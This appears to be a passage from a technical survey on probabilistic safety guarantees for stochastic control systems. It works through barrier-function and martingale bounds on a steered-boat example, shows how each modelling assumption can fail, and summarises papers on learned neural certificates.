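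The slower decay is needed because rare, large disturbances can make a big loss much more likely than a Gaussian tail with the same variance would suggest. Take the gust from the first section that is nonzero one time in a hundred and then equals +1 or −1, so its variance is 0.01. Over 90 steps, a Gaussian tail with that variance would put the chance of losing 10 metres at 7 × 10⁻²⁵. But ten gusts in the same direction are enough to lose 10 metres, and the probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Freedman's bound is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is valid and fairly tight. The sub-Gaussian bound with this gust's smallest proxy, 0.094, is also valid but much looser, at 0.0027. Freedman's inequality is therefore well suited to disturbances that are usually small and occasionally large.

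### The cost of a long horizon

When the margin may shrink on average, the bounds use only part of the starting margin. They replace h(0) with h(0) − cK for a fixed loss of c per step, and with α^K h(0) under the barrier condition. For α = 0.99, a starting margin of 30 metres counts as 12.1 metres over 90 steps and 0.54 metres over 400. Over 90 steps, this raises Freedman's bound from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.11. The proof also gives less weight to early shocks, and including this lowers the bound to 0.015.

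This pessimism is justified if the margin actually shrinks by 1% per step, because after 400 steps the system is at the edge of the safe set and will almost certainly leave soon. But a system that returns to the middle can satisfy the same condition, and its bound is then far too high. One example is the steered boat in the channel, with banks at 8 metres and h = 8 − |x|. When the boat is in the middle, a gust in either direction reduces the margin, by half a metre on average. The barrier condition therefore holds only for α up to 0.9375, so after 100 steps the bound counts the 8-metre margin as 1.3 centimetres. The fixed-loss condition needs c = 0.5, which uses up the margin in 16 steps. Yet the tube certified this boat for 1,000 steps with a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

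The fault lies in the choice of h. A different function can describe the same safe set:

h(x) = 1 − cosh(5x)/cosh(40).

This function is zero at the banks and almost exactly 1 across most of the channel, so a gust in the middle barely lowers it. Its expected decrease per step is greatest about 5.2 metres from the middle and is at most 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. Ville's inequality, with 1 as the function's upper bound, then bounds the exit probability over 1,000 steps by 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 12,000. Changing the function tightened the bound more here than any change of inequality could. This is harder for a system with many coordinates, where nobody can find the function by hand. Cosner and colleagues name optimizing h without changing the safe set as a promising way to tighten their bounds.

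### Simulations and a walking robot

Cosner and colleagues tested their bound on the system x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + w(k), with h(x) = x, for up to 400 steps. They drew the shocks w(k) from three distributions: a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], a standard Gaussian truncated at −1 and 1, and a skewed distribution that gives −1 with probability 1/6 and +0.2 otherwise. The paper gives 1/3 as a limit on the standard deviation, but this must be the variance, since the uniform shock has a standard deviation of 0.58.

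Because this system drifts to the edge of its safe set, they bounded the probability that the state ever falls below some level −ε outside the set. They compared the bound with 1,000 simulated runs and with a worst-case analysis, which allowed the state to fall almost to −100. The bound was above the simulated frequencies for all three distributions and was much less cautious than the worst-case analysis.

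The bound also loosens quickly as the horizon grows. If the state starts at zero and the shocks have variance 1/3, the formula bounds the chance of falling below −30 by 3.4% over 100 steps and by 99% over 400. Such a fall is extremely unlikely in either case, because the state's long-run standard deviation is about 4.

In a second study, a simulated two-legged robot walks past a round obstacle. The model is an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a fixed height, and the controller chooses where to put each foot. At every step, a random disturbance of size at most d changes the robot's position and velocity. The margin is the distance to the obstacle's edge. This distance has no upper limit, so Ville's bound does not apply.

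The controller replaces the obstacle with the half-plane behind its nearest edge, which makes the barrier condition easier to compute and slightly stricter. Of the foot placements that satisfy this condition, it then chooses the one closest to the placement that would give the desired walking speed. For Freedman's inequality, Cosner and colleagues derive a jump bound of 5d/3 and a variance bound of d²/2. A general method that uses only the size limit would give 2d and d². Halving the variance bound doubles the exponent in the Gaussian range.

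They ran 5,000 trials at three steps per second, with several values of d and α, and plotted the observed failure rates against the bound. The bound changed smoothly with the size of the disturbance, whereas a worst-case analysis can give only the earliest step at which a collision is possible. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. The guarantee covers only the instants at which the model updates, not the motion between them. In addition, 5,000 trials are too few to check failure rates much below 1 in 1,000. They left testing on a physical robot for later work.

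A lower bound on the exit probability makes it easier to tell when an upper bound is loose. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, derive such lower bounds, in the form of upper bounds on the chance of staying safe, without requiring the function they use to be bounded above.

### Limiting the risk at each step

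The barrier condition restricts only the average next margin, so a safety filter built on it behaves the same in light and heavy wind. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the next margin to be at least αh(k) with probability at least 1 − δ. If the controller can always meet this condition, the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K.

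They show how to check the condition from the mean and variance of the next margin, using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. This works for modest requirements, but the bound shrinks much more slowly than a Gaussian tail. A total failure probability of one in a million over 90 steps requires δ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the average next margin must exceed αh(k) by about 9,500 standard deviations.

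The simulations use δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only 12%. That permits up to 88% of runs to fail, but far fewer did. A filter based on the average alone did not meet the guarantee, but its setting of α = 0.01 could let the average margin fall by 99% in one step. On a slippery, slanted course, a real four-legged robot with a filter based on 5,000 recorded disturbances stayed in bounds in four of five runs. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the disturbances, it consistently left the course.

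### The claim of certain safety in continuous time

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; journal version 2021) made the refuted claim that a barrier condition can keep a noisy system safe forever. Andrew Clark also co-authored the rebuttal. His condition, the continuous-time form of the barrier condition, requires the safety margin h to have an average rate of change of at least −h. It still gives a guarantee over a finite time T. If h never exceeds B, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of exit within that time by 1 − (h(0)/B)e^(−T). When h starts at three quarters of B, the bound is 0.72 at T = 1 and above 0.99 at T = 5.

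Clark's paper also used a reciprocal barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The simplest example is 1/h. Clark's proof for it used the same faulty induction, but So and colleagues found no counterexample and proved the result another way. To see why it holds in a simple case, suppose the controller keeps the average growth rate of 1/h at or below a constant a. Then 1/h + a(T − t) is a nonnegative supermartingale, so 1/h reaches a level N before time T with probability at most (1/h(0) + aT)/N. This bound goes to zero as N grows, so 1/h never becomes infinite and h never reaches zero.

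The condition is hard to meet. Noise of strength s in the margin raises the average of 1/h at a rate of s²/h³, because 1/h curves upwards, and a drift μ away from the edge lowers it at a rate of μ/h². To balance these effects, the controller needs a drift of about s²/h near the edge, twice the s²/(2h) that is strictly necessary. If s is 0.1 metres per square root of a second, the required speed is 1 metre per second at a centimetre from the edge and 100 metres per second at a tenth of a millimetre.

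*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already observed that control inputs must be unbounded at the boundary.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give other conditions under which a system is certain to stay in its safe set, and a weaker version that guarantees only a stated probability of staying there.

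### When the controller cannot see the state exactly

All the bounds so far assume the controller knows the margin. With noisy sensors it has only an estimate, and the true margin may be negative while the estimate is still positive. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) bounds the exit probability in this case by adding a buffer η. The true margin can become negative only if the estimated margin falls to η or below, or the estimation error reaches η.

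The estimated margin is the expected margin given the measurements, and its unpredictable changes form a martingale. If each change has variance proxy σ² and each estimation error has variance proxy τ², then for α = 1 the bound is

exit probability ≤ exp(−(h(0) − η)²/(2Kσ²)) + (K + 1) exp(−η²/(2τ²)),

where h(0) is the initial estimate. A larger buffer makes the first term larger and the second smaller, and a computer can quickly find the best compromise.

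For the drifting boat with h(0) = 30, K = 90 and σ² = 1/3, the bound is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ if measurements are perfect. If τ is 1 metre, the best buffer is about 5.7 metres and the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵. If τ is 3 metres, the bound is about 1.4 × 10⁻². A measurement error that is small compared with the margin can therefore weaken the guarantee by several orders of magnitude.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise and a linear margin, the standard Kalman filter supplies both proxies in advance. Other systems require estimates of both proxies, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Lin and Egerstedt compared the bound with 500 simulated runs of a linear system at several noise levels, and the observed exit frequency was always below the bound.

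The controller also requires a larger expected margin when its uncertainty is greater. This precaution matters in practice, although the bound does not account for it. In a planning test among many obstacles, 99% of the controller's 500 paths avoided collisions, compared with 69% for a controller that restricted only the average. A controller that limited the risk at each step avoided collisions on 95.8% of its paths but reached the goal in only 12.6% of runs.

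### Conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient

If an engineer fails to find a suitable h, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the method is too weak to prove it. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, rules out the second possibility for a class of diffusions. The result requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, and noise that acts in every direction at every state.

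The certificate is a function v(x, t) of the state x and the remaining time t. It must satisfy four conditions:

1. As the system runs and the remaining time shrinks, v does not rise on average.
2. On the boundary of the safe set, v is at least 1.
3. When no time remains, v is at least 0.
4. At every permitted starting state, with the whole horizon T remaining, v is at most the failure level p.

The exit probability is then at most p by Ville's inequality, because v is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below p and is at least 1 if the system leaves the safe region. Making v depend on the remaining time avoids the losses of the fixed-α method.

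Conversely, if the exit probability is strictly below p from every permitted start, Xue proves that some polynomial v satisfies all four conditions. The exit probability itself meets the first condition with equality, but it jumps from 0 to 1 where the boundary meets the end of the horizon, so no polynomial can approximate it closely there. Xue therefore starts from the exit probability for a slightly longer horizon, which is smooth. Adding a small positive term makes every inequality strict, and a polynomial then approximates the result. Because the original exit probability is strictly below p, there is room for the small errors these steps introduce.

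For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for v by sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it in terms of squares. Under standard algebraic assumptions, the search succeeds at some finite degree whenever the exit probability is strictly below p. Nobody knows that degree in advance, so a failed search at one degree doesn't show that the exit probability is p or higher.

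Xue tests the method on Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the middle of the interval from −1 to 1 and runs for one unit of time. The true exit probability is at most 0.634. The search certifies an upper bound of 0.8 with a polynomial of degree 4, 0.7 with degree 8 and 0.66 with degree 16. In a two-dimensional example where the true probability is 0.15, it certifies a bound of 0.16 with degree 12. Both probabilities are far larger than any safety requirement would allow, so the examples do not show what degree a one-in-a-million bound would need.

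The computation required rises steeply with the number of coordinates. A polynomial of degree 16 has 153 coefficients for a system with one coordinate and about 68 million for a drone with twelve.

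## The assumptions, and what fails without each

The probability in a certificate is only as good as the assumptions behind it. For the steered boat, x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k) with banks at 8 metres, the certificate is an argument with six premises:

1. Independence: each gust is independent of all earlier gusts.
2. Zero mean: the gusts push neither left nor right on average.
3. Light tails: each gust is sub-Gaussian.
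4. Additive noise: the gust adds to the boat's position, and its strength does not depend on that position.
5. Chance: nobody chooses the gusts.
6. Known constants: the variance proxy of a gust is at most 1/3, and the steering multiplies the boat's offset by 0.9.

The premises imply that at any one step, the boat is past a bank with probability at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The table shows what happens when each premise fails on its own. The third column gives the actual chance of being past a bank at a late step, and the last column gives the bound an engineer can still prove after a repair.

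| Premise | How it fails | Actual chance | Bound after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Independence | One gust repeats forever | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Independence | Successive gusts have correlation 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Zero mean | A steady wind adds 0.3 to every gust | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Light tails | Power-law gusts with the same variance | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.027 |
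| Additive noise | The steering factor is 0.6 or 1.2 at random | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| Chance | An attacker chooses the gusts | 1 | none |
| Known constants | The true proxy is 2/3 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

In every row but the first, the actual chance is far above 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the original certificate is false.

### Independence

The proof uses independence to multiply the gusts' moment generating functions, the step that accounts for cancellation between gusts. Suppose instead that the wind produces one random gust w and repeats it forever. Each gust is still uniform on [−1, 1], but the gusts never cancel. The boat settles at 10w, which is past a bank whenever |w| > 0.8. This happens with probability 0.2.

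Real wind is somewhere in between. Suppose each gust repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a fresh draw. Successive gusts then have correlation ρ = 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by a tenth with each further step. This multiplies the long-run variance of the boat's position by (1 + 0.9ρ)/(1 − 0.9ρ), which is about 9.5. The standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 4.1 metres, so the banks are less than two standard deviations away.

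The martingale bounds hold without full independence, as long as the next gust has mean zero given the past and its size or variance given the past has a known limit. Cosner and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds under any change of distribution that respects those limits. For example, the wind might pick a strength between 0 and 1 once and keep it, while a fresh coin flip sets the direction of each gust. The gusts are then dependent, but each still has mean zero given the past. The Gaussian-tail bound holds if the engineer uses the largest proxy that any strength allows, which is 1, and the single-step bound is then 0.0046. Correlated gusts violate even the mean-zero condition, because after a gust of 0.8, the next one has an expected value of 0.72.

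Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, call the assumption of independence over time "often unrealistic" and give a method for linear systems that does not need it. The engineer supplies an upper limit on the variance of the disturbance and on how slowly its correlation fades. Their formula then increases the variance added at each step by enough to cover the correlation. For the boat, the factor is 9.5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 19 for the gust that repeats forever, and both are exact. The method loses the Gaussian-tail bound, because a limit on the variance supports only Chebyshev's inequality, which certifies 0.26 and 0.52 for these two cases, and only for one step at a time.

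A second fix keeps the Gaussian tail but requires a model of the wind. If the wind follows w(k+1) = 0.9w(k) + v(k) with independent shocks v(k), the engineer can treat the wind as part of the state and apply the usual bound to the shocks. For the same variance as before, the bound is 0.29 at 8 metres, slightly worse than Chebyshev's inequality, because Gaussian-tail bounds are weak within two standard deviations. If the banks were 20 metres away, the bound would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.042 from Chebyshev's inequality.

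### Zero mean

A sub-Gaussian variable has mean zero by definition, so a steady wind violates the assumption. If the wind adds 0.3 metres to every gust, the boat drifts sideways until its offset reaches 3 metres, where the steering, which removes a tenth of the offset, cancels the added 0.3 metres. The nearer bank is then 5 metres away instead of 8. The chance that the boat is past that bank at a late step is about 2 in 100,000, roughly a thousand times the certified limit.

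An engineer who knows about the wind can include it in the undisturbed path, and the Gaussian-tail bound at 5 metres is then 8 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer knows only that the steady part lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the set-erosion method of Liu and colleagues can treat it as a worst-case disturbance. This gives the same bound, even if the steady part changes over time. However, the engineer has to give up three metres of channel on each side, including in calm weather.

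Bias does more harm where no steering opposes it. If the wind has a bias of 0.3 metres per step towards the bank, the unsteered boat that starts 30 metres away drifts 27 metres closer in 90 steps, and Freedman's bound rises from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.86. Even a bias of one centimetre per step, which takes more than ten thousand measured gusts to detect reliably, moves this boat 90 centimetres, compared with 10 centimetres for the steered boat.

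A random gust that repeats forever is equivalent to a constant bias drawn at random once. We therefore cannot tell from the records of a single voyage whether the wind on the next voyage will have the same bias or a new one.

### Light tails

The Chernoff argument also requires the expected value of exp(λw) to be finite. It is infinite for every positive λ if the probability of a gust larger than z falls only as a power of z. For example, if each gust has a random direction and a size of at least 1/3 metre, and the size exceeds z with probability 1/(27z³), the variance is 1/3, the same as for the uniform gust. But about one gust in 14,000 exceeds 8 metres, which carries the boat from the middle of the channel past a bank in a single step.

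Under light tails, the boat reaches a bank because many moderate gusts happen to push the same way, while under heavy tails the cause is usually one enormous gust. Biswas, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe*, call these the "conspiracy principle" and the "catastrophe principle". For a sum of independent heavy-tailed variables, the chance of exceeding a very high level is almost the same as the chance that the largest term alone exceeds it. Höll and Barkai (2021), in *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments*, trace this result to 1964 and extend it to random walks with correlated increments. In one of their main examples, the increments follow the boat's equation. They simulated two steps of such a process and found that, in the 1% of runs with the largest shocks, the correlation between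 the largest shock and the largest increment was 0.999 for power-law shocks and 0.119 for uniform ones.

Older gusts can also put the boat past a bank, but they are less likely to. The effect of a gust from j steps ago has shrunk to 0.9^j of its original size, so the gust must have exceeded 8/0.9^j metres to put the boat past a bank now. The chance of that is 0.9^(3j) times the chance for a fresh gust. Adding these chances over all j gives 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.7, times the chance for a fresh gust. A theorem of Grincevičius and Grey, which *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) restates, confirms this factor in the limit of large distances. The boat's position has the same power-law exponent as the gusts, and feedback control cannot make its tail lighter.

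The boat has about an 8% chance of hitting a bank within 1,000 steps. To reduce this to one in a million, the banks would have to be about 333 metres from the middle. For uniform gusts, the union-bound tube needed 8.7 metres.

Some bounds need only a few moments of the gusts, so they hold even under heavy tails. Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.027 at a single step. For the whole path, the square of the position rises on average by at most 1/3 per step, so x(k)² + (K − k)/3 is a nonnegative supermartingale. Ville's inequality then bounds the exit probability by K/192, which is about 5% for ten steps and reaches 1, where it is uninformative, at 192 steps. Mestres and colleagues give a condition that needs even less, only the mean of the next safety margin and an upper limit on the margin. None of these bounds can certify a one-in-a-million risk in a channel of reasonable width.

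Satellite navigation has long dealt with this problem, since errors from satellite clocks, orbits and reflected signals often have heavy tails. Engineers replace the error distribution with a Gaussian overbound, a Gaussian wide enough to have at least as much probability in each tail at every distance. DeCleene proved in 2000 that for symmetric errors with a single peak, the overbound also holds for sums of errors, and so for the computed position. Covering the tails requires a large σ, which greatly exaggerates ordinary errors. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, use a Cauchy distribution near the centre and a Gaussian farther out. This lowers the vertical protection level, the limit on height error that the system can guarantee, by 15% on average for symmetric errors. For asymmetric errors, the reduction is 21% to 47% compared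 with two earlier methods.

An overbound fits the recorded errors. No Gaussian can overbound a true power law, so the method assumes that errors larger than any yet recorded are sufficiently rare.

In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a hedge fund's losses by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*). A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, while the power-law gusts above would produce a 25-standard-deviation gust about once in 80,000 steps. Either the fund's model had the wrong kind of tail or its standard deviation was much too small, and we can't tell which from the remark alone.

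### Additive noise

In the tube's proof, each shock multiplies the expected exponential by at most exp(λ²σ²/2), wherever the system is. This bound fails if the noise grows with the state. Suppose the boat's rudder is unreliable, so that the factor at each step is 0.6 or 1.2 with equal chance, instead of always 0.9. The average is still 0.9 and the gusts are still uniform. But a factor of 1.2 increases the boat's offset by a fifth, which adds more metres the farther out the boat is.

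Harry Kesten's theory of such processes, which Biswas and colleagues summarize, gives the consequence. Let M be the random factor. If the expected value of ln M is negative, the position settles into a long-run distribution. If M can also exceed 1, the tail of that distribution is generally a power law with exponent κ, where κ solves

E[M^κ] = 1.

For the boat, κ is about 3.3. Its position has a tail almost as heavy as with the power-law gusts, even though neither the gusts nor the rudder has a heavy tail here. Late in the run, the boat is past a bank at about one step in 200.

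Biswas and colleagues found this transition in a model of bacterial growth based on measurements of single cells. A cell's size at birth is (αa + β) multiplied by a random factor with mean 1, where a is the previous generation's size at birth. In their main example, the random factor lies between 0.5 and 2. For α up to 0.5, even the largest factor cannot make the process expand, and cell sizes stay within fixed limits. For α between 0.5 and about 1.03, sizes have a power-law tail, and above that no long-run distribution exists. Earlier models required only α < 1, which keeps the average size finite but allows power-law tails. The measured bacteria satisfy the stricter condition that keeps sizes within fixed limits.

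The same threshold appears in algorithms that approach a solution through noisy corrections. Chen, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2023), in *Concentration of Contractive Stochastic Approximation*, study the case where the noise can grow in proportion to the error, so a large error permits large noise, which can enlarge the error further. If the contraction factor plus the noise strength is at most 1, they obtain a Gaussian-type tail for step sizes that shrink like 1/k. If the sum exceeds 1, they show that even an exponential tail is impossible in general. Their step sizes shrink over time, so the results do not carry over directly to a boat whose equation never changes.

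Over a short horizon, the tail depends on whether the factor is bounded. If X and Y are independent standard Gaussians, the moment generating function of their product is 1/√(1 − λ²) for |λ| < 1 and infinite otherwise. A Gaussian steering error multiplied by a Gaussian offset therefore has a tail that falls only like exp(−z). Such variables are called sub-exponential because the bound on their moment generating function holds only for |λ| below some limit.

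If the factor is bounded, the position stays sub-Gaussian over any finite number of steps, as Moussa and colleagues show for linear systems. But the variance proxy has to assume the worst factor every time. For the boat with the unreliable rudder, this multiplies the old proxy by 1.44 at each step. The single-step bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴ after five steps and 0.65 after ten, when Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.034. Moussa and colleagues therefore also derive a sub-exponential bound, which uses an average over the random factors where the sub-Gaussian bound uses the worst case. The required margin is then

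√(2v ln(1/p)) for moderate p, and s ln(1/p) + v/(2s) for small p,

where v is a variance proxy and 1/s is the limit on λ. The second expression grows faster as p shrinks. In their example with three coordinates, the two methods give equal margins at p ≈ 0.0045 after nine steps. The sub-exponential bound is better for milder requirements, and the sub-Gaussian bound is better for stricter ones. Neither helps with the unreliable rudder in the long run, because the moment generating function of a power law is infinite.

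The most effective fix is a better rudder. If the factor always stays between 0.85 and 0.95, the boat's deviation shrinks at every step, and the ordinary bound holds with L = 0.95. That bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 7,000 times the original figure.

### Chance, not an opponent

Strictly speaking, the other premises already rule out an opponent, because gusts that someone aims at the bank do not have mean zero given the past. The premise that there is no opponent still deserves its own place because engineers check the others against past data, and an attacker can imitate random wind while they collect it.

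An attacker who controls the gusts can simply choose the sixteen-gust push that random wind almost never produces.

Worst-case analysis covers this case, but it has to allow for the attack at all times. A steady push of m metres per step carries the boat towards 10m metres, so the boat is safe from every attack if and only if no gust can exceed 0.8 metres. In the general form that Cosner and colleagues give for their barrier condition, a margin that starts safe and never falls more than b below its expected value can never drop below −b/(1 − α).

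If the attacker controls only part of the disturbance, the engineer can combine the two kinds of analysis. Suppose the attacker can see where the boat is and add up to 0.3 metres per step to the random gusts. This push cancels out of the deviation, as a control input does. It can move the undisturbed path by at most 3 metres, so the boat leaves the safe region only if the random gusts move it the other 5. The single-step bound is 0.0016, twice the bound for a steady wind, because the attacker can wait to see which way the random gusts have taken the boat.

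Distributionally robust methods also lie between pure chance and the worst case. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025), an opponent chooses the distribution of the disturbance at every step from those within a Wasserstein distance θ of a nominal distribution. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

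For the boat, suppose that gusts can never exceed 1 metre and that the nominal distribution is uniform. At θ = 0 the opponent has no choice. At θ = 1 the opponent can push at full strength every time, which is the worst case. In between, the opponent can shift the mean of each gust by at most θ and so move the boat by at most 10θ metres. Hoeffding's lemma covers the remaining randomness, and the single-step bound is

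2 exp(−(8 − 10θ)²/10.5).

This is 0.0046 at θ = 0, 0.019 at θ = 0.1 and 0.19 at θ = 0.3.

Without a hard limit on the gusts, even a tiny θ can make failure likely. Moving 1/700 of the probability by 7 metres changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01, so the opponent may send an 8-metre gust about once in 700 steps. This gives a 76% chance of hitting a bank within 1,000 steps. A distributionally robust certificate in this setting therefore depends heavily on whether the engineer can justify a limit on single shocks.

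We also need a way to obtain the radius θ. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) does this in two ways. For the vehicle itself, an adaptive controller that compensates for model errors guarantees a radius without samples of the disturbance. For the surroundings, the radius comes from bounds on how far a finite sample can differ from the true distribution.

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*. Their filter lets a high-performance controller run and switches to a backup controller with a safety certificate when necessary, so it only has to search for when to switch. It compares the failure rate in sampled runs with a threshold adjusted for the Wasserstein radius. They tested it on models that include a racing car and a fighter jet. A radius based on samples allows for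 the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, but it does not protect against an attacker who was inactive while the engineer collected the data.

### Known constants

The boat's single-step bound is 2 exp(−18.2), and the number 18.2 is inversely proportional to σ². If the true σ² is twice the assumed value, the exponent halves and the exponential factor rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. This happens if uniform gusts reach 1.41 metres instead of 1. An error in the Lipschitz constant also changes the bound through this exponent.

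Stricter certificates are more sensitive to errors in the assumed proxy. If the true proxy is 10% above the assumed one, the correct bound for the boat is five times the stated one. For a stated bound of 1%, the same error makes the correct bound only 1.6 times as large.

Estimating the proxy from data is harder than estimating a variance. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, write the smallest valid proxy as the largest value, over all λ, of

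(2/λ²) ln E[exp(λw)].

At λ = 0 this expression equals the variance, which a modest sample can estimate accurately, but at large λ it depends on rare, large values that the sample may not contain. Suppose a gust is zero except once in 10,000 times, when it is +1 or −1. An engineer who records 1,000 gusts has about a 90% chance of recording only zeros, and would then estimate a proxy of zero. The true proxy is about 0.05, which is 500 times the variance.

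Liu, Xu and Xing prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. If the shocks can follow any sub-Gaussian distribution with a proxy below some limit, no method's worst-case error goes to zero as the sample grows. If the shocks also lie in [−1, 1], the worst-case error does go to zero, but only at the rate 1/√(ln n) for n samples. At that rate, going from a million samples to a trillion reduces the error by a factor of about 1.4.

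The proxy is much easier to estimate for many distributions than in the worst case. For uniform gusts, Liu, Xu and Xing's method has a typical error of about 0.3/√n, so 10,000 gusts give the proxy to within 1%. The method searches only over a range of λ that widens slowly as the sample grows, because the estimate is unstable at larger values. If the distribution is not sub-Gaussian, the estimate grows without limit as the sample grows, which can eventually reveal heavy tails. *Tight Non-asymptotic Inference via Sub-Gaussian Intrinsic Moment Norm* (2023) describes direct estimation from the empirical moment generating function as infeasible, and offers a plot for judging whether a finite sample looks sub-Gaussian. But no sample can prove that the wind has one of the easier distributions.

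A physical limit on the gusts avoids the estimation problem, but on its own it gives only the earlier bound of 0.0046. Combining the limit with data gives a better bound. A certificate for banks at 8 metres does not need the sub-Gaussian inequality for every λ, because the Chernoff argument uses only λ = 4.6 for the newest gust and smaller values for older ones. If no gust exceeds 1 metre, exp(λw) cannot exceed about 96 at these values, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in the sample average of exp(λw). With a million recorded gusts, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that the correct bound is at most about a quarter above the estimated one. This requires the recorded gusts to be independent and to come from the same wind that the boat will meet.

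## Learned controllers and learned certificates

The controllers so far have been simple rules such as u = −0.4x. Many robots instead use a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning tunes these weights by trial and error to raise the controller's average score, which gives no guarantee about rare failures. The supermartingale bounds still apply if the engineer knows the state, the update rule and the distribution of the disturbances, but they need a suitable function of the state, such as the hyperbolic cosine used for the steered boat. Such a function is hard to guess for a robot under a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to represent it.

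### Training a certificate

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, consider tasks in which a system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe set. For a failure level p, their certificate is a function V of the state with four properties:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
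3. V is at least 1/p at every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/p, its expected next value is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches 1/p is at most p. The steady average decrease in V rules out wandering forever, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − p. This guarantee has no time horizon because the task ends when the system arrives.

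A training program first adjusts the weights of V to reduce violations of these properties at a finite set of states, using sampled disturbances to estimate the expected next values. A separate program, the verifier, then checks V over the whole region. If the check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the training set, and the cycle repeats until a V passes or time runs out. The training program can adjust the controller's weights in the same cycle.

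The check has to cover infinitely many states. The verifier lays a grid over the region so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of V, the update rule and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V τ. It changes the control by at most L_π τ, hence the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the next value of V by at most L_V times that. If the expected decrease at every grid point exceeds the sum,

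τ L_V (L_f(1 + L_π) + 1),

then V decreases on average at every state in between as well.

The verifier must also prove a bound on V's expected next value, since an average over sampled disturbances only estimates it. It divides the range of the disturbance into small cells, finds an upper bound on V's next value in each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. If all the checks pass, the four properties hold for the model everywhere in the region, regardless of how the training program found V. A failed check proves nothing about the system, since another V might pass.

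### The price of a steep certificate

The steered boat shows that a stronger certificate can need a much finer grid. Suppose the boat starts at most 4 metres from the middle and must come within 2 metres of it before hitting a bank at 8 metres. The function V(x) = |x|/4 equals 2 at the banks, so it certifies a success probability of only 50%, and checking it takes about 60 grid points. The function cosh(x)/cosh(4) reaches 54.6 at the banks and certifies 98.2%. But its maximum slope is 267 times as large, and its average decrease near the target is only 0.004, so the same check needs about 190,000 points.

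This conflict follows from the conditions, because V must rise from 1 at the starting states to 1/p at the unsafe ones. For a failure probability of one in a million, that means rising from 1 to a million. Most of the cells in the example, however, are needed only because the verifier uses the steepest slope everywhere. A verifier that bounds the slope separately in each cell could use small cells near the target and large ones near the banks, and would need roughly a hundred cells.

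The number of coordinates is a harder problem. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) introduced the propose-and-check cycle for stochastic systems and used a spacing of τ = 0.002 for one of their examples. Covering their region at that spacing takes at least 52,500 points with two coordinates and about 10¹² with five. The disturbance also has to be divided into cells at each point.

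### The first certified neural controllers

Lechner and colleagues certified neural controllers for a linear system with limited control and an inverted pendulum, each with two coordinates and bounded random disturbances. The runs took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum. They used the certificates to prove that each system reaches a small region around its equilibrium with probability 1, but assumed that it cannot leave that region afterwards.

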